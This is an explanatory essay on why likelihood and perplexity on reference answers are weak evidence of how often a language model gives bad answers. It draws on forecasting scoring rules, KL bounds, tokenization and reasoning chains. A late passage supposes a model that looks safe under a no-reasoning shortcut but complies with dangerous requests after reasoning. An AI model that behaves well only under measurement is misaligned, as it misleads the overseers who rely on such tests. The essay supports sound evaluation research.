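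But the choice of which cases to score must not depend on the models being compared. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) describes a hypothetical weather agency that wants to know whether its system B predicts heavy rain better than its system A. If the agency scores only the hours in which at least 20 mm fell, B's developers score best by forecasting the average rainfall they would expect if at least 20 mm fell, however unlikely that is. If it scores only the hours for which A forecast at least 20 mm, B's developers can't influence the selection and score best with honest forecasts. But A's developers can then avoid every comparison by never forecasting 20 mm or more.

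A score on selected prompts also supports conclusions only about similar prompts. For example, a low loss on a collection of everyday questions about cooking and travel is weak evidence about how the model responds to someone asking for a poison.

Filtering the answers can also change the mix of prompts. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard, and people write one answer to each. If 90 per cent of the answers to easy prompts are good, but only 10 per cent of the answers to hard prompts are, then 90 per cent of the prompts left after a reviewer discards the bad answers will be easy. The average loss will then depend mostly on prompts that people already answer well. Developers can prevent this by choosing the set of prompts first and commissioning new answers until each prompt has a good one.

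### Conditional and censored likelihood

Forecasters who care most about extreme outcomes can concentrate on them without losing propriety. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008), in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, proposed two scores for this purpose. They were thinking of financial risk, where the region of interest is large losses. For text the region would be the *good set* G, which contains every acceptable answer to a prompt, whether or not anyone has written it down. Let q(G) be the total probability that the model gives to the answers in G. The two scores for an answer y are:

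| | If y is in G | If y is not in G |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional likelihood score | −ln(q(y) / q(G)) | 0 |
| Censored likelihood score | −ln q(y) | −ln(1 − q(G)) |

Each outcome can be revealed in two stages, first whether it falls in the region and then, if it does, exactly what it is. The conditional score uses only the second stage. It divides by q(G), the probability the forecaster gave the region, so a forecaster gains nothing by shifting probability into the region. The censored score uses both stages, and when an outcome falls outside the region, it penalises a forecaster who gave too little probability to outcomes there.

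Both scores correct the ranking in the simulation with the extremist. With the region set to outcomes above 1.64, Lerch and colleagues report average censored scores of 0.164 for the perfect forecaster, 0.204 for the unconditional one and 2.205 for the extremist. Diks and colleagues tested the scores on normally distributed outcomes, with the region set to those below −2.5. They compared the correct forecast with a rival that gave more probability to extreme values. The ordinary log score restricted to this region almost always ranked the wrong forecast higher. The conditional and censored scores both ranked the correct one higher, and the censored score separated the two forecasts more clearly.

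The conditional score is insensitive to the total probability of the region, as *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2016) points out. This is a serious weakness for text. In the forum example, both models give the first correct answer twice the probability of the second, so their conditional scores are identical, even though one would give bad advice forty times as often as the other. The paper also shows that the censored score equals the conditional score plus an ordinary log score for predicting whether the outcome falls in the region.

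To answer that question, one needs to record that a case fell outside, but not its details. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) replaces all outside outcomes with a single symbol. In the paper's example, Jim wins a car if he draws the one silver ball from a vase that also holds two orange balls and three blue ones. He believes the vase holds one silver, four orange and one blue, while his friend Pam believes it holds two silver, one orange and three blue. Pam's beliefs are closer to the truth by 0.20 nats of KL divergence, but Jim is exactly right about his chance of winning, so he has the better expected score once orange and blue count as the same outcome.

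Forecasters disagree about how much these scores add. Lerch and colleagues found that statistical tests based on them were generally no better at identifying the superior forecast than tests based on the plain log score over all cases. Holzmann and Klar reply that these scores are meant to ignore errors outside a chosen region, which the plain log score cannot do. For comparisons restricted to such a region, de Punder and colleagues prove that a test based on the censored likelihood is the most powerful possible.

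Computing the censored score for a language model requires two things that a file of preferred answers does not contain. The first is an unfiltered sample of answers to each prompt, or at least the good answers and a count of the bad ones. The rejected answers in preference data are a poor substitute. Every pair includes one by design, so their number doesn't measure how often people write bad answers, and some of them may be acceptable.

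The second is q(G), which is easy to calculate for a temperature forecast, where it is the probability of exceeding a threshold. For text, it is a sum of probabilities over every acceptable answer, including rewordings that nobody has listed. The practical way to estimate it is to have the model write many answers and a judge decide which are acceptable, but this takes more work than the likelihood test.

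Reducing all bad answers to one symbol also hides how bad they are. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, a 2026 paper on the same construction in survival analysis, notes that a censored score can recover only what remains identifiable after censoring. A model whose bad answers are merely unhelpful could therefore get the same score as one whose bad answers are dangerous. Using separate symbols for mild and severe failures would help, but the sample would have to be large enough to include some severe ones.

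Even with all these data, the censored score is optimised by the unfiltered distribution, including its share of bad answers, which the developer of an assistant does not want. The forum example has only one bad answer, so the average censored score equals the log score on all forum answers, and it favours the model that gives bad advice 40 per cent of the time, by 1.05 to 2.23. That model predicts the forum better but is the wrong choice for answering its users. The censored score would suit an assistant only if the reference answers came from writers who never give a bad one. The penalty for outside outcomes would then never apply, and the score would reduce to the ordinary log-likelihood of preferred answers.

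## How much of the score reflects bad answers

Even when every reference answer comes from an expert who never gives a bad one, a model can lose log-likelihood either by putting probability on bad answers or by favouring good answers other than the ones the experts wrote. A developer checking whether the model is aligned cares mainly about the bad answers, which usually account for a tiny part of the score.

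### Splitting the loss in two

As before, let G be the good set for a prompt and q(G) the total probability that the model gives to it. For an answer y in G, write q(y | G) for q(y) / q(G), the model's probability of y given that it writes a good answer. Then q(y) = q(G) × q(y | G), and taking logarithms gives

−ln q(y) = −ln q(G) − ln q(y | G)

The first term depends only on the *bad-answer rate*, 1 − q(G), which is the share of bad answers users would get if the software sampled each token from the model's distribution. The second term is the conditional likelihood score from the previous section. It is large when the model gives more probability to other good answers, perhaps ones that differ in wording or length.

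Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, divide texts in the same way. They sort all plausible strings into valid ones and errors, and define a model's error rate as the total probability it gives to the errors. As *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) observes, a model that gives every string some probability is bound to produce falsehoods occasionally, so what matters is how often. The first term is small even at rates that no developer would accept:

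| Bad-answer rate | First term (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 |
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 2.30 |
| 99% | 4.61 |

A 300-token answer at an average of 0.8 nats per token has a total loss of 240 nats. If the model gives bad answers 1 per cent of the time, they account for about 0.01 of those 240 nats. Eliminating them, with everything else unchanged, would lower the perplexity of 2.23 by less than 0.0001. If an assistant helps someone make a poison once in 100,000 conversations, that adds only 0.00001 nats to its loss.

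These figures assume the same rate of bad answers for every prompt. Bad answers add more to the first term when they cluster on a few prompts, because −log q(G) rises steeply as q(G) approaches zero. But even if a model gives bad answers 99 per cent of the time on one prompt in 99 and never on the rest, for an overall rate of 1 per cent, the first term averages only 0.05 nats.

The second term can easily be much larger than the first. If, at each of the 300 tokens, the model moves 1 per cent of the probability of the expert's token to an equally acceptable synonym, its answers are as good as before, but the loss on the expert's answer rises by 3 nats. The first term would reach 3 nats only if 95 per cent of the model's answers were bad.

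In an extreme case from Kalai and colleagues, the first term is zero. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, if that counts as a valid answer. But it assigns zero probability to anything else, so its loss on an expert's explanation is infinite.

### A model that outputs noise 99 per cent of the time

Image generation researchers encountered this problem before language models became assistants. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) describe a model that has an excellent likelihood but produces terrible images. They credit the argument to a paper by van den Oord and Dambre from the same year.

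Take a good model with distribution g and a useless one with distribution b, which might produce white noise. Build a third model that uses g 1 per cent of the time and b the other 99 per cent. Its loss on a real image y is

−ln(0.01 g(y) + 0.99 b(y)) ≤ −ln(0.01 g(y)) = −ln g(y) + ln 100

The inequality holds because dropping the noise term can only lower the probability. The combined model's log-likelihood per image is therefore at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, lower than the good model's, even though 99% of the images it produces are noise. Theis and colleagues report that the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats even on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

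The argument is algebraic, so it also applies to text. If g writes only good answers and b only bad ones, the extra loss is exactly 4.61 nats, as in the last row of the table above. For the 300-token answer, this raises the total loss from 240 to 244.6 nats and the perplexity from 2.23 to 2.26. A model that never gives a bad answer but has a 2 per cent higher loss on every token would do worse, with a total loss of 244.8 nats.

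Teacher forcing helps explain why the penalty is so small. The software gives the combined model the opening of the expert's answer, which is strong evidence about which of the two parts would have written it. Once the opening is 10,000 times as probable under g as under b, the weight on g has risen from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. From then on, the combined model's predictions are almost identical to g's, and it incurs almost no further penalty. In free generation, the combined model is not given a good opening, so 99 per cent of its answers are bad from the start.

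The same construction can make a model's answers much better while its likelihood gets worse. Theis and colleagues replace the noise with a stored set of realistic images. In a text version, a model that gives bad answers 30 per cent of the time could instead give a single memorised, approved answer in 99 cases out of 100 and answer as before in the rest. Its bad-answer rate would fall to 0.3 per cent, but its loss would rise by 4.61 nats unless the experts wrote that exact answer.

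Theis and colleagues advise evaluating a model on the job it is meant to do, rather than rejecting likelihood altogether. They point out that the model that mostly produces noise could still be excellent at classifying images or filling in missing pixels, because it then starts from a real image, which makes the weight on the good part close to 1. A language model that only has to continue a person's draft is in a similar position. An assistant, however, has to write answers, and likelihood is least informative for that job. Theis and colleagues also warn that judging models by their samples favours those that have memorised their training data, and *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016) reports that the visual quality of samples can mislead.

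Perhaps nobody would build such a model, and there is some evidence that likelihood and quality go together in practice. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Gerhard and others, which found that image models with better likelihoods were also better at fooling human observers. But the images were small patches, and all the models had been trained to maximise likelihood. Theis and colleagues caution that the correlation may disappear among models trained for different objectives. Developers train assistants for several objectives in turn, so a correlation among pure text predictors may not hold among assistants.

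### Why more test answers do not help

In one special case, the likelihood exactly measures the difference between two models' bad-answer rates. If the models divide their probability among the good answers in the same proportions, their second terms are equal and cancel. A model with a bad-answer rate of 1 per cent then has a loss 0.0102 nats lower than one with a rate of 2 per cent on every good answer to the prompt, so a single test answer would be enough to measure the difference without sampling error.

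Real models differ in both terms, so the difference between their losses varies from answer to answer, and its average over a test set has a sampling error. If the standard deviation of the difference is 10 nats, it takes four million answers to reduce the standard error to 0.005 nats, roughly the level needed to detect an average difference of 0.01 nats.

Even four million answers would measure only the sum of the two differences. Suppose that one model turns out to average exactly 240 nats and another exactly 238. The first could have a bad-answer rate of 0.1 per cent and the second a rate of 50 per cent:

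| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-answer rate | 0.1% | 50% |
| First term | 0.001 | 0.693 |
| Second term | 239.999 | 237.307 |
| Total loss | 240 | 238 |

The rates could equally be the other way round if the second terms were slightly different. A larger collection of good answers gives more precise estimates of the totals, but does not show how each total divides into its terms. Working that out requires an estimate of q(G) from another source, such as answers the model writes itself.

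When each prompt has only one acceptable answer, this problem does not arise, because the second term is zero and the loss on the whole answer is −ln q(G). But perplexity can still be low when a model fails, as Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* for one such task, copying a string of bits. Their theorem covers a broad class of Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Suppose such a model can copy some endless string correctly and with complete certainty, however much of it the prompt contains. Then there are other strings that the model fails to copy, and their perplexity comes arbitrarily close to the minimum of 1 as they get longer.

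The paper tests this with two strings, one made only of 0s and one made of 0s with a 1 at the end. As the strings grew longer, both a small Transformer trained on copying and Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google, became less able to copy the final 1. Yet the perplexities of the two strings converged, although Gemma's results were noisy. This happens because perplexity averages the loss over tokens, as in the task of finding a path through a graph. If the model gives the final 1 a probability of 0.001 and is certain of the 999 0s before it, the total loss is 6.9 nats but the perplexity is only 1.007.

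### What a small divergence guarantees

The likelihood does put a limit on the bad-answer rate if the model is close enough to the experts. Let p(y) be the probability that the experts write y, with p(G) = 1 because they never give a bad answer. Substituting q(G) × q(y | G) for q(y) in the KL divergence from p to q gives

KL = Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y)) = −ln q(G) + Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y | G))

The last sum is also a KL divergence, from the experts' distribution to the model's distribution over good answers, so it cannot be negative. The total is therefore at least −ln q(G), which rearranges to

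1 − q(G) ≤ 1 − e^(−KL)

| KL divergence per answer (nats) | Highest possible bad-answer rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

The limit also holds for averages over many prompts, because 1 − e^(−KL) rises more and more slowly as the divergence grows. A model reaches the limit exactly when it divides its probability among the good answers in the same proportions as the experts, so that all of the divergence comes from bad answers.

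The divergence here is measured over whole answers. To guarantee that no more than about 1 per cent of 300-token answers are bad, the model's divergence from the experts must be at most 0.01 nats in total, or 0.00003 nats per token. If the experts' entropy is 240 nats per answer and the model's loss is 1 per cent higher, the divergence is 2.4 nats, which guarantees only that at most 91 per cent of answers are bad. In practice, developers also don't know the experts' entropy, so they can't tell which row of the table applies.

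The direction of the divergence also matters. The divergence from the model to the experts would be infinite for any model that gives some probability to a bad answer, because the experts give bad answers zero probability.

The guarantee is much weaker if some of the reference answers are bad. Bretagnolle and Huber proved a more general inequality in 1978, which *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) discusses. It limits the difference between two distributions' probabilities for any set of outcomes to √(1 − e^(−KL)). At 0.01 nats, that limit is 10 percentage points instead of 1. In the forum example, 16 per cent of the answers that annotators chose from random pairs were bad. For a model within 0.01 nats of that collection of chosen answers, the inequality guarantees only that fewer than about 26 per cent of its answers are bad.

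Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error rate. A model that matched an error-free source exactly would make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of training data. To see what happens with less data, they turn the model into a classifier, which labels a string valid if the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold. They test the classifier on an equal mixture of valid strings and random errors. If there are far more possible errors than valid strings and the model is well calibrated, its error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier.

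The classifier does badly on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. By the KL bound, such a model has an average divergence of at least 0.22 nats on questions about birthdays. The real figure may be several times higher, since a model that has to guess among 365 dates loses 5.9 nats on each question. But if birthdays make up one question in a hundred, a loss of 5.9 nats on every one would add only 0.06 nats to the average across all questions.

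### Lower loss, ten times as many bad answers

The two terms can also pull in opposite directions, so that the model with the better likelihood gives more bad answers. Consider a prompt with two good answers, each of which makes up half of the test set, and one bad answer:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first good answer | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the second good answer | 0.45 | 0.09 |
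| Probability of the bad answer | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| First term | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Second term, on average | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| Average loss | 0.80 | 1.26 |

Model A has the lower loss but gives ten times as many bad answers. Avoiding the bad answer lowers model B's loss by 0.1 nats relative to model A's, but favouring one good answer over the other raises it by 0.55. The KL bound doesn't help either, because it is exact for model A, at 10 per cent, but allows a bad-answer rate of up to 43 per cent for model B, whose true rate is 1 per cent.

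Whether model B is better depends on whether its lopsidedness matters. If the two good answers both explain how a fridge works, users need only one, so B is clearly better. If they represent two reasonable views on a political question, a developer might want the model to give both equally often, and B's lopsidedness would itself be a fault.

How the software picks tokens also affects the comparison. Developers often sample at a *temperature* below 1, which makes probable tokens even more probable. Assume that each answer in the table is a single token. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Model A then gives the bad answer 2.4 per cent of the time and model B about 0.01 per cent, so the gap widens from a factor of 10 to about 200. If the software always picks the most probable token, neither model ever gives the bad answer.

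Always picking the most probable answer does not in general make the likelihood a reliable guide, though. Veličković and colleagues analyse a model that chooses between two options and always has the same confidence c in its choice. If it is right in a fraction a of cases, its average loss is

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 90 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.47 nats. One that is right 85 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.85 has a loss of 0.42. The second has the lower loss because its confidence matches its accuracy, while the first incurs a loss of 4.6 nats on each mistake. This ranking is sensible if the models are judged as forecasters, but a user who sees only the chosen option would get fewer mistakes from the first. The paper tracked a small model as it was trained to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number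 of ones, and found such misleading comparisons mainly when the test data differed from the training data.

### Mild and dangerous answers count the same

Because the log score is local, the first term depends on how much probability the model puts on bad answers, but not on which ones. Suppose two models are given a question about how many tablets of a medicine a patient may take in a day, and the correct answer is 2. Both give 2 a probability of 0.9, but one gives the remaining 0.1 to 3 tablets and the other gives it to 20. Both have a loss of 0.11 nats. Their Brier scores are also identical because the Brier score, although not local, treats all wrong answers alike.

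Meteorologists have scores that would tell these models apart. The most popular for quantities such as temperature is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery describe it as the sum of the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as whether the outcome is at most 2, at most 2.1 and so on. It also has a simpler form:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E is the average. The first part is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the second corrects for the forecast's spread, which makes the score proper. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same units as the outcome. The model that sometimes recommends 3 tablets scores 0.01, and the one that sometimes recommends 20 scores 0.18.

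CRPS works only for numbers, but it belongs to a larger family that Waghmare and Ziegel call *kernel scores*. These replace the distance |X − y| with another measure of how different two outcomes are, subject to a mathematical condition that keeps the score proper. In principle the outcomes could be texts, if a program represented each answer as a point in space and measured the distance between points. One can estimate the score from a sample of the model's answers, without its probabilities. But sampling gives up the main advantage of the likelihood test, which is that the model doesn't have to write anything.

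Distance is also a poor measure of harm. Recommending 4 tablets and recommending none are equally far from the correct answer of 2, but the first risks an overdose and the second leaves the patient untreated. An answer can also score well because it lies between two likely ones. If a forecast gives 0 and 10 a probability of 0.49 each and 5 a probability of 0.02, its CRPS is better when 5 occurs than when 0 or 10 does. A text answer that combines two good treatments could similarly be close to both and still be dangerous.

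CRPS also gives little weight to rare failures, even severe ones. When a forecast puts a small probability r on an outcome at a distance d from the truth, and the rest on the truth itself, the score is r² × d. A model that recommends 20 tablets once in a thousand answers scores 0.00002, about 550 times better than the model that recommends 3 tablets in every tenth answer. Yet most developers would worry far more about the 20 tablets. To reflect that, a measure has to weight each bad answer by the harm it would do, which requires someone to judge the answers the model actually gives.

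## Wording, length, author and hidden reasoning

Most of the loss on a good answer comes from how the model divides its probability among good answers. That division depends on style, length and authorship, which are weak evidence of how often the model gives bad answers.

Style alone can have a large effect on likelihood. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) had commercial models answer the same questions in several styles, with the correct solutions to work from and up to three attempts at a correct answer. On a set of school maths problems, Mistral 7B, a small language model, had a perplexity of 2.09 on step-by-step answers and 1.96 on more direct answers by Claude. Over a 200-token answer, that gap amounts to 13 nats of log-likelihood. Raising a model's bad-answer rate from 1 to 50 per cent, with everything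 else unchanged, would lower the log-likelihood of a good answer by only 0.7 nats.

The same paper explains the sensitivity with a formula. Let s(y, r) measure how similar in meaning the model's answer y is to the reference r. Averaged over the answers the model would write, this gives

F(r) = Σ P(y | x) s(y, r)

If s is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, F(r) is the model's probability of r, so likelihood is the strictest version of this measure. A more lenient s would give credit for paraphrases but would require a sample of the model's answers, as the kernel scores do.

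### Tokens, bytes and length

Models from different developers split text into tokens differently, which changes perplexity even when the probability of the text is the same. Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, counted tokens in 1,000 answers in Nepali written with Latin letters. Gemma 2 used 2.72 tokens per word and Mistral 7B used 3.30. Suppose both models have a total loss of 430 nats on a 100-word answer that takes up 800 bytes, the units in which computers store text:

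| | Gemma 2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 272 | 330 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 1.58 | 1.30 |
| Perplexity | 4.86 | 3.68 |
| Bits per byte | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Both models find the answer equally probable, yet Mistral's perplexity is about a quarter lower. The last row avoids the problem by dividing by the length in bytes, which is the same for every model:

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

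The ln 2 converts nats to bits. For a collection of texts, one adds up the losses and the bytes before dividing. One can use the result to compare models on the same text, but not to compare texts in different scripts. Devanagari, the usual script for Nepali, takes three bytes per character, while a basic Latin letter takes one.

Length causes a different problem when one model scores two answers to the same prompt. Suppose a terse answer has 20 tokens with an average loss of 1.5 nats, and a thorough one has 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.5:

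| | Total loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Terse answer | 30 | 4.48 |
| Thorough answer | 100 | 1.65 |
| Terse answer plus 100 tokens of stock phrases | 40 | 1.40 |

Total loss ranks the terse answer first, but perplexity ranks the thorough one above it. The total is the right measure of how probable an exact text is, but it favors almost any short answer over almost any long one. Li considers the per-token average often more suitable for comparing answers of different lengths. But padding can improve the average, as the last row shows. Adding a hundred tokens of stock phrases, at only 0.1 nats each, gives the terse answer the best perplexity of the three. Li also warns that rare tokens can distort differences between scores. For example, an unusual name with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 nats to the total.

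### Who wrote the answers

Language models predict text by other language models better than they predict text by people. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, had several models answer questions in mathematics, programming and common sense that already had worked answers by people. They then measured the perplexity of all the answers under Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. Answers by GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Mistral and Llama 2 had much lower perplexity than the human ones, even when the model that wrote the answer and the model that scored it came from different companies.

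Length may explain part of the gap. On the algebra problems, GPT-4's answers averaged 327 tokens and the human answers 162. If both had a total loss of 160 nats, their perplexities would be 1.63 and 2.68, respectively. People who write solutions for a dataset tend to skip steps, and each skipped step makes the next token harder to predict. Comparing total losses would help separate length from familiarity, but it would favor the human answers because they are shorter.

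Whatever the cause, the effect makes it risky to take all the preferred answers from one model. Suppose a developer collects answers from GPT-4 and uses them to compare two assistants, one of which was trained on GPT-4's output. That assistant will probably score better because it has picked up GPT-4's phrasing, even if it gives bad advice more often. If the preferred answers all come from a dozen lawyers at one firm, the score partly measures how well a model imitates that firm's style.

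Developers can check for this by commissioning answers to the same prompts from several authors, including people and at least two unrelated models, and scoring each author's answers separately. If an assistant scores higher than the others on one author's answers but lower on the rest, its advantage probably comes from style. If it scores higher on every author's answers, style is a less likely explanation, but the assistant could still just be better at predicting text in general.

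### The few tokens that decide

Whether a model refuses, lies or helps often depends on a few tokens, while perplexity averages over all of them. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the tokens that alignment training changes. They generated answers to 1,000 prompts with tuned assistants, always picking the most probable token, and checked how the corresponding base model ranked each token in the same place. On average, the base model also ranked 77.7 per cent of the tokens first and 92.2 per cent in its top three. Most of the rest were stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In one example, the base model also ranked first the fact the user had asked for, "Chihuahua".

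Ranks can hide changes in probability, since a token can stay in first place while its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.95. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) therefore compared whole distributions before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-32B, the distributions were almost identical at more than 83 per cent of positions with one training method and at more than 98 per cent with another. Supervised fine-tuning changed considerably more positions.

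The team also showed that the few changed tokens matter. They replaced a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices as the base model wrote its solutions, and its accuracy gradually rose to the trained model's level. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions reduced the trained model's accuracy to the base model's level.

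For safety, the important tokens tend to come early. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared aligned models with their base versions on harmful answers and found by far the largest differences at the first few tokens. It also found that base models mostly continued safely once an answer had opened with a refusal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) likewise reports that safety training changes early positions most. But the pattern depends on the training method. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also made unsafe text much less likely between the 20th and 100th tokens, lowering log-probabilities there by 9.0 on average, compared with 3.3 for a baseline.

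Suppose the preferred answer to a dangerous request is a 100-token refusal, and the first token determines whether the model refuses. One model refuses 99 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. Both have an average loss of 0.5 nats on the other 99 tokens, because any model given the start of a refusal can predict the rest fairly well. Their perplexities on the whole answer are 1.64 and 1.65. A slight difference in how they phrase refusals could easily reverse the ranking.

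Scoring only the decisive tokens would solve the problem if developers knew which they were. *Nudging* (2024) could help locate them, because it found that base models are usually uncertain where aligned models disagree with them. The base model gave its first choice a probability below 0.5 at only 11 per cent of positions, but these included more than 80 per cent of the disagreements. Many of those disagreements are about style, however, so somebody would still have to pick out the ones that matter. A list of important words would not be enough either. In *Sparse but Critical*, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at the positions where the distribution changed most, but the distribution hardly changed in most places where "the" occurred.

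These studies all examine model-written text. In a human expert's answer, more of the ordinary tokens would probably be surprising, so the decisive tokens would account for an even smaller share of the total surprisal.

### Unfamiliar material

Likelihood can become less informative when prompts differ from the model's training data. The best-known measurement of this involves a related use of perplexity, in which a model scores its own output. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarise BBC news articles and had people rate its summaries from 1 to 5. They measured agreement between perplexity and the ratings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.256 on BBC articles and 0.068 on chat conversations. Ignoring ties, the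 summary with the lower perplexity was rated higher in about 63 per cent of pairs on the BBC articles and 53 per cent on the conversations.

The ratings covered at most 100 summaries from each source, so each figure has a standard error of about 0.07 or more, and the fall is at most about two standard errors. The relationship was weak even on familiar material. But the paper found a similar, smaller decline in translation, and its examples make the result easy to believe. The model often "summarized" CNN articles by stating that all images are copyrighted, yet its summaries of CNN articles tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. Combining perplexity with a measure of how far the input and output were from the training data raised tau across all sources combined from 0.300 to 0.422.

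Pant and colleagues provide newer evidence with fixed reference answers, which is closer to the test of alignment. They fine-tuned four small models to answer in Romanized Nepali, a form of the language with few training resources. They then compared bits per byte on 1,000 reference answers with chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the model's own answers overlap with the references:

| | Bits per byte (lower is better) | chrF++ (higher is better) |
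|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.726 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.779 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.821 | 30.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.842 | 29.0 |

Llama-3.2-3B had a clear advantage over Qwen2.5-3B in likelihood, but the answers it generated were no closer to the references. The likelihood gap between Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B was only half as large, yet Qwen's answers were noticeably closer to the references than Gemma's.

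The disagreement was clearer before fine-tuning. With the same prompt format, Llama-3.1-8B had a better likelihood than Llama-3.2-3B (2.03 bits per byte against 2.23), but it returned blank answers to 141 of the 1,000 prompts, compared with 4 for the smaller model. The two models split the references into identical tokens, so tokenization can't explain the mismatch. The experiment shows that a model can have a better likelihood and still fail in a way as obvious as returning blank answers. It doesn't establish that unfamiliarity with the language caused the mismatch, because it has no comparison with a familiar language and overlap with a single reference is a crude measure of quality.

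### Answers that follow hidden reasoning

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, and the user may never see it. The same model can reach the same answer by many different chains, so the probability of an answer y is a sum over all of them:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) P(y | x, z)

Here z is a chain of thought, P(z | x) is the probability that the model writes it, and P(y | x, z) is the probability of the answer once it has. There are far too many chains to add up. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, estimate the sum by having the model write N chains, computing the probability of the reference answer after each, and averaging:

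ln P(y | x) ≈ ln [ (P(y | x, z₁) + … + P(y | x, z_N)) / N ]

The probability of the reference answer has to be averaged across the model's chains of reasoning before taking the logarithm. Suppose a model gives the answer a probability of 0.9 after half of its chains and 0.001 after the other half. It writes that answer 45 per cent of the time, so the true loss is 0.80 nats. Taking the logarithm for each chain first and then averaging gives 3.51 nats. A second model that gives the answer a probability of 0.05 after every chain has a loss of 3.00 nats by either method. Taking the logarithm first would therefore rank the second model above the first, even though the first gives the answer nine times as often.

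With a single chain per answer, there is nothing to average before taking the logarithm, so the expected estimate is the wrong figure, 3.51. With 32 chains, the expected estimate is within about 0.02 nats of the truth. Kwiatkowski and colleagues use both, but compute the 32-chain version less often. The estimate of the log-likelihood is too low on average for any number of chains. *RLP* (2025), a paper on reasoning during pretraining, proves that this error disappears only if the chain makes no difference to the prediction, so the error is largest for models whose chains vary most.

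For long answers, even 32 chains may be far too few. If the answer's log-probability is normally distributed across chains with a standard deviation of 5 nats, the sum depends mostly on rare chains that make the answer unusually likely. An estimate from 32 chains would typically miss them and be several nats too low. *RAVR* (2025), a training method, finds such chains by showing the model the reference answer first. It then corrects for how much less likely the model would be to write each chain without having seen the answer. The result is still a lower bound on the log-likelihood, but it can be much closer to the true value.

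One shortcut is to leave the chain empty and score the answer directly after the prompt. This measures P(y | x, z) only for the empty chain, which the model may almost never produce in use. A model might solve a hard sum 95 per cent of the time after working through it but only 10 per cent of the time without, so the shortcut would understate its ability. Another model might refuse a dangerous request when it has to answer at once but comply after reasoning about it. The shortcut would then make that model look safe, because it leaves out the reasoning that leads the model to comply.

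The software can distort the measurement further if it puts the reference answer where the model would normally start its chain of thought. There, the model will give the opening of a polished answer a low probability, however good the answer is. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) found that words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" are typical of the places where reasoning models diverge from other models.

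An empty chain of thought is the right choice only for an assistant that also answers without thinking. For other reasoning models, the likelihood test is much less appealing because the model has to write many chains for each answer and the score varies from run to run.

### Which services return probabilities

Outsiders often cannot run the test on commercial models. On OpenAI's developer forum, one user wrote in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that log-probabilities had been unavailable for the company's reasoning models since the first one, o1-preview. A later thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, includes a similar error message. But users in that thread did get log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 when they switched reasoning off. The feature was unreliable, and asking for several alternatives to each token often caused a server error. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*,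 a user reported getting an empty list whenever the answer had to follow a fixed data format.

OpenAI's migration guide for GPT-5.6 still lists a setting without reasoning, but that doesn't mean the model returns log-probabilities. According to a reply in the Google forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Gemini did not support log-probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply was about Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old, and did not cover Google's own interface.

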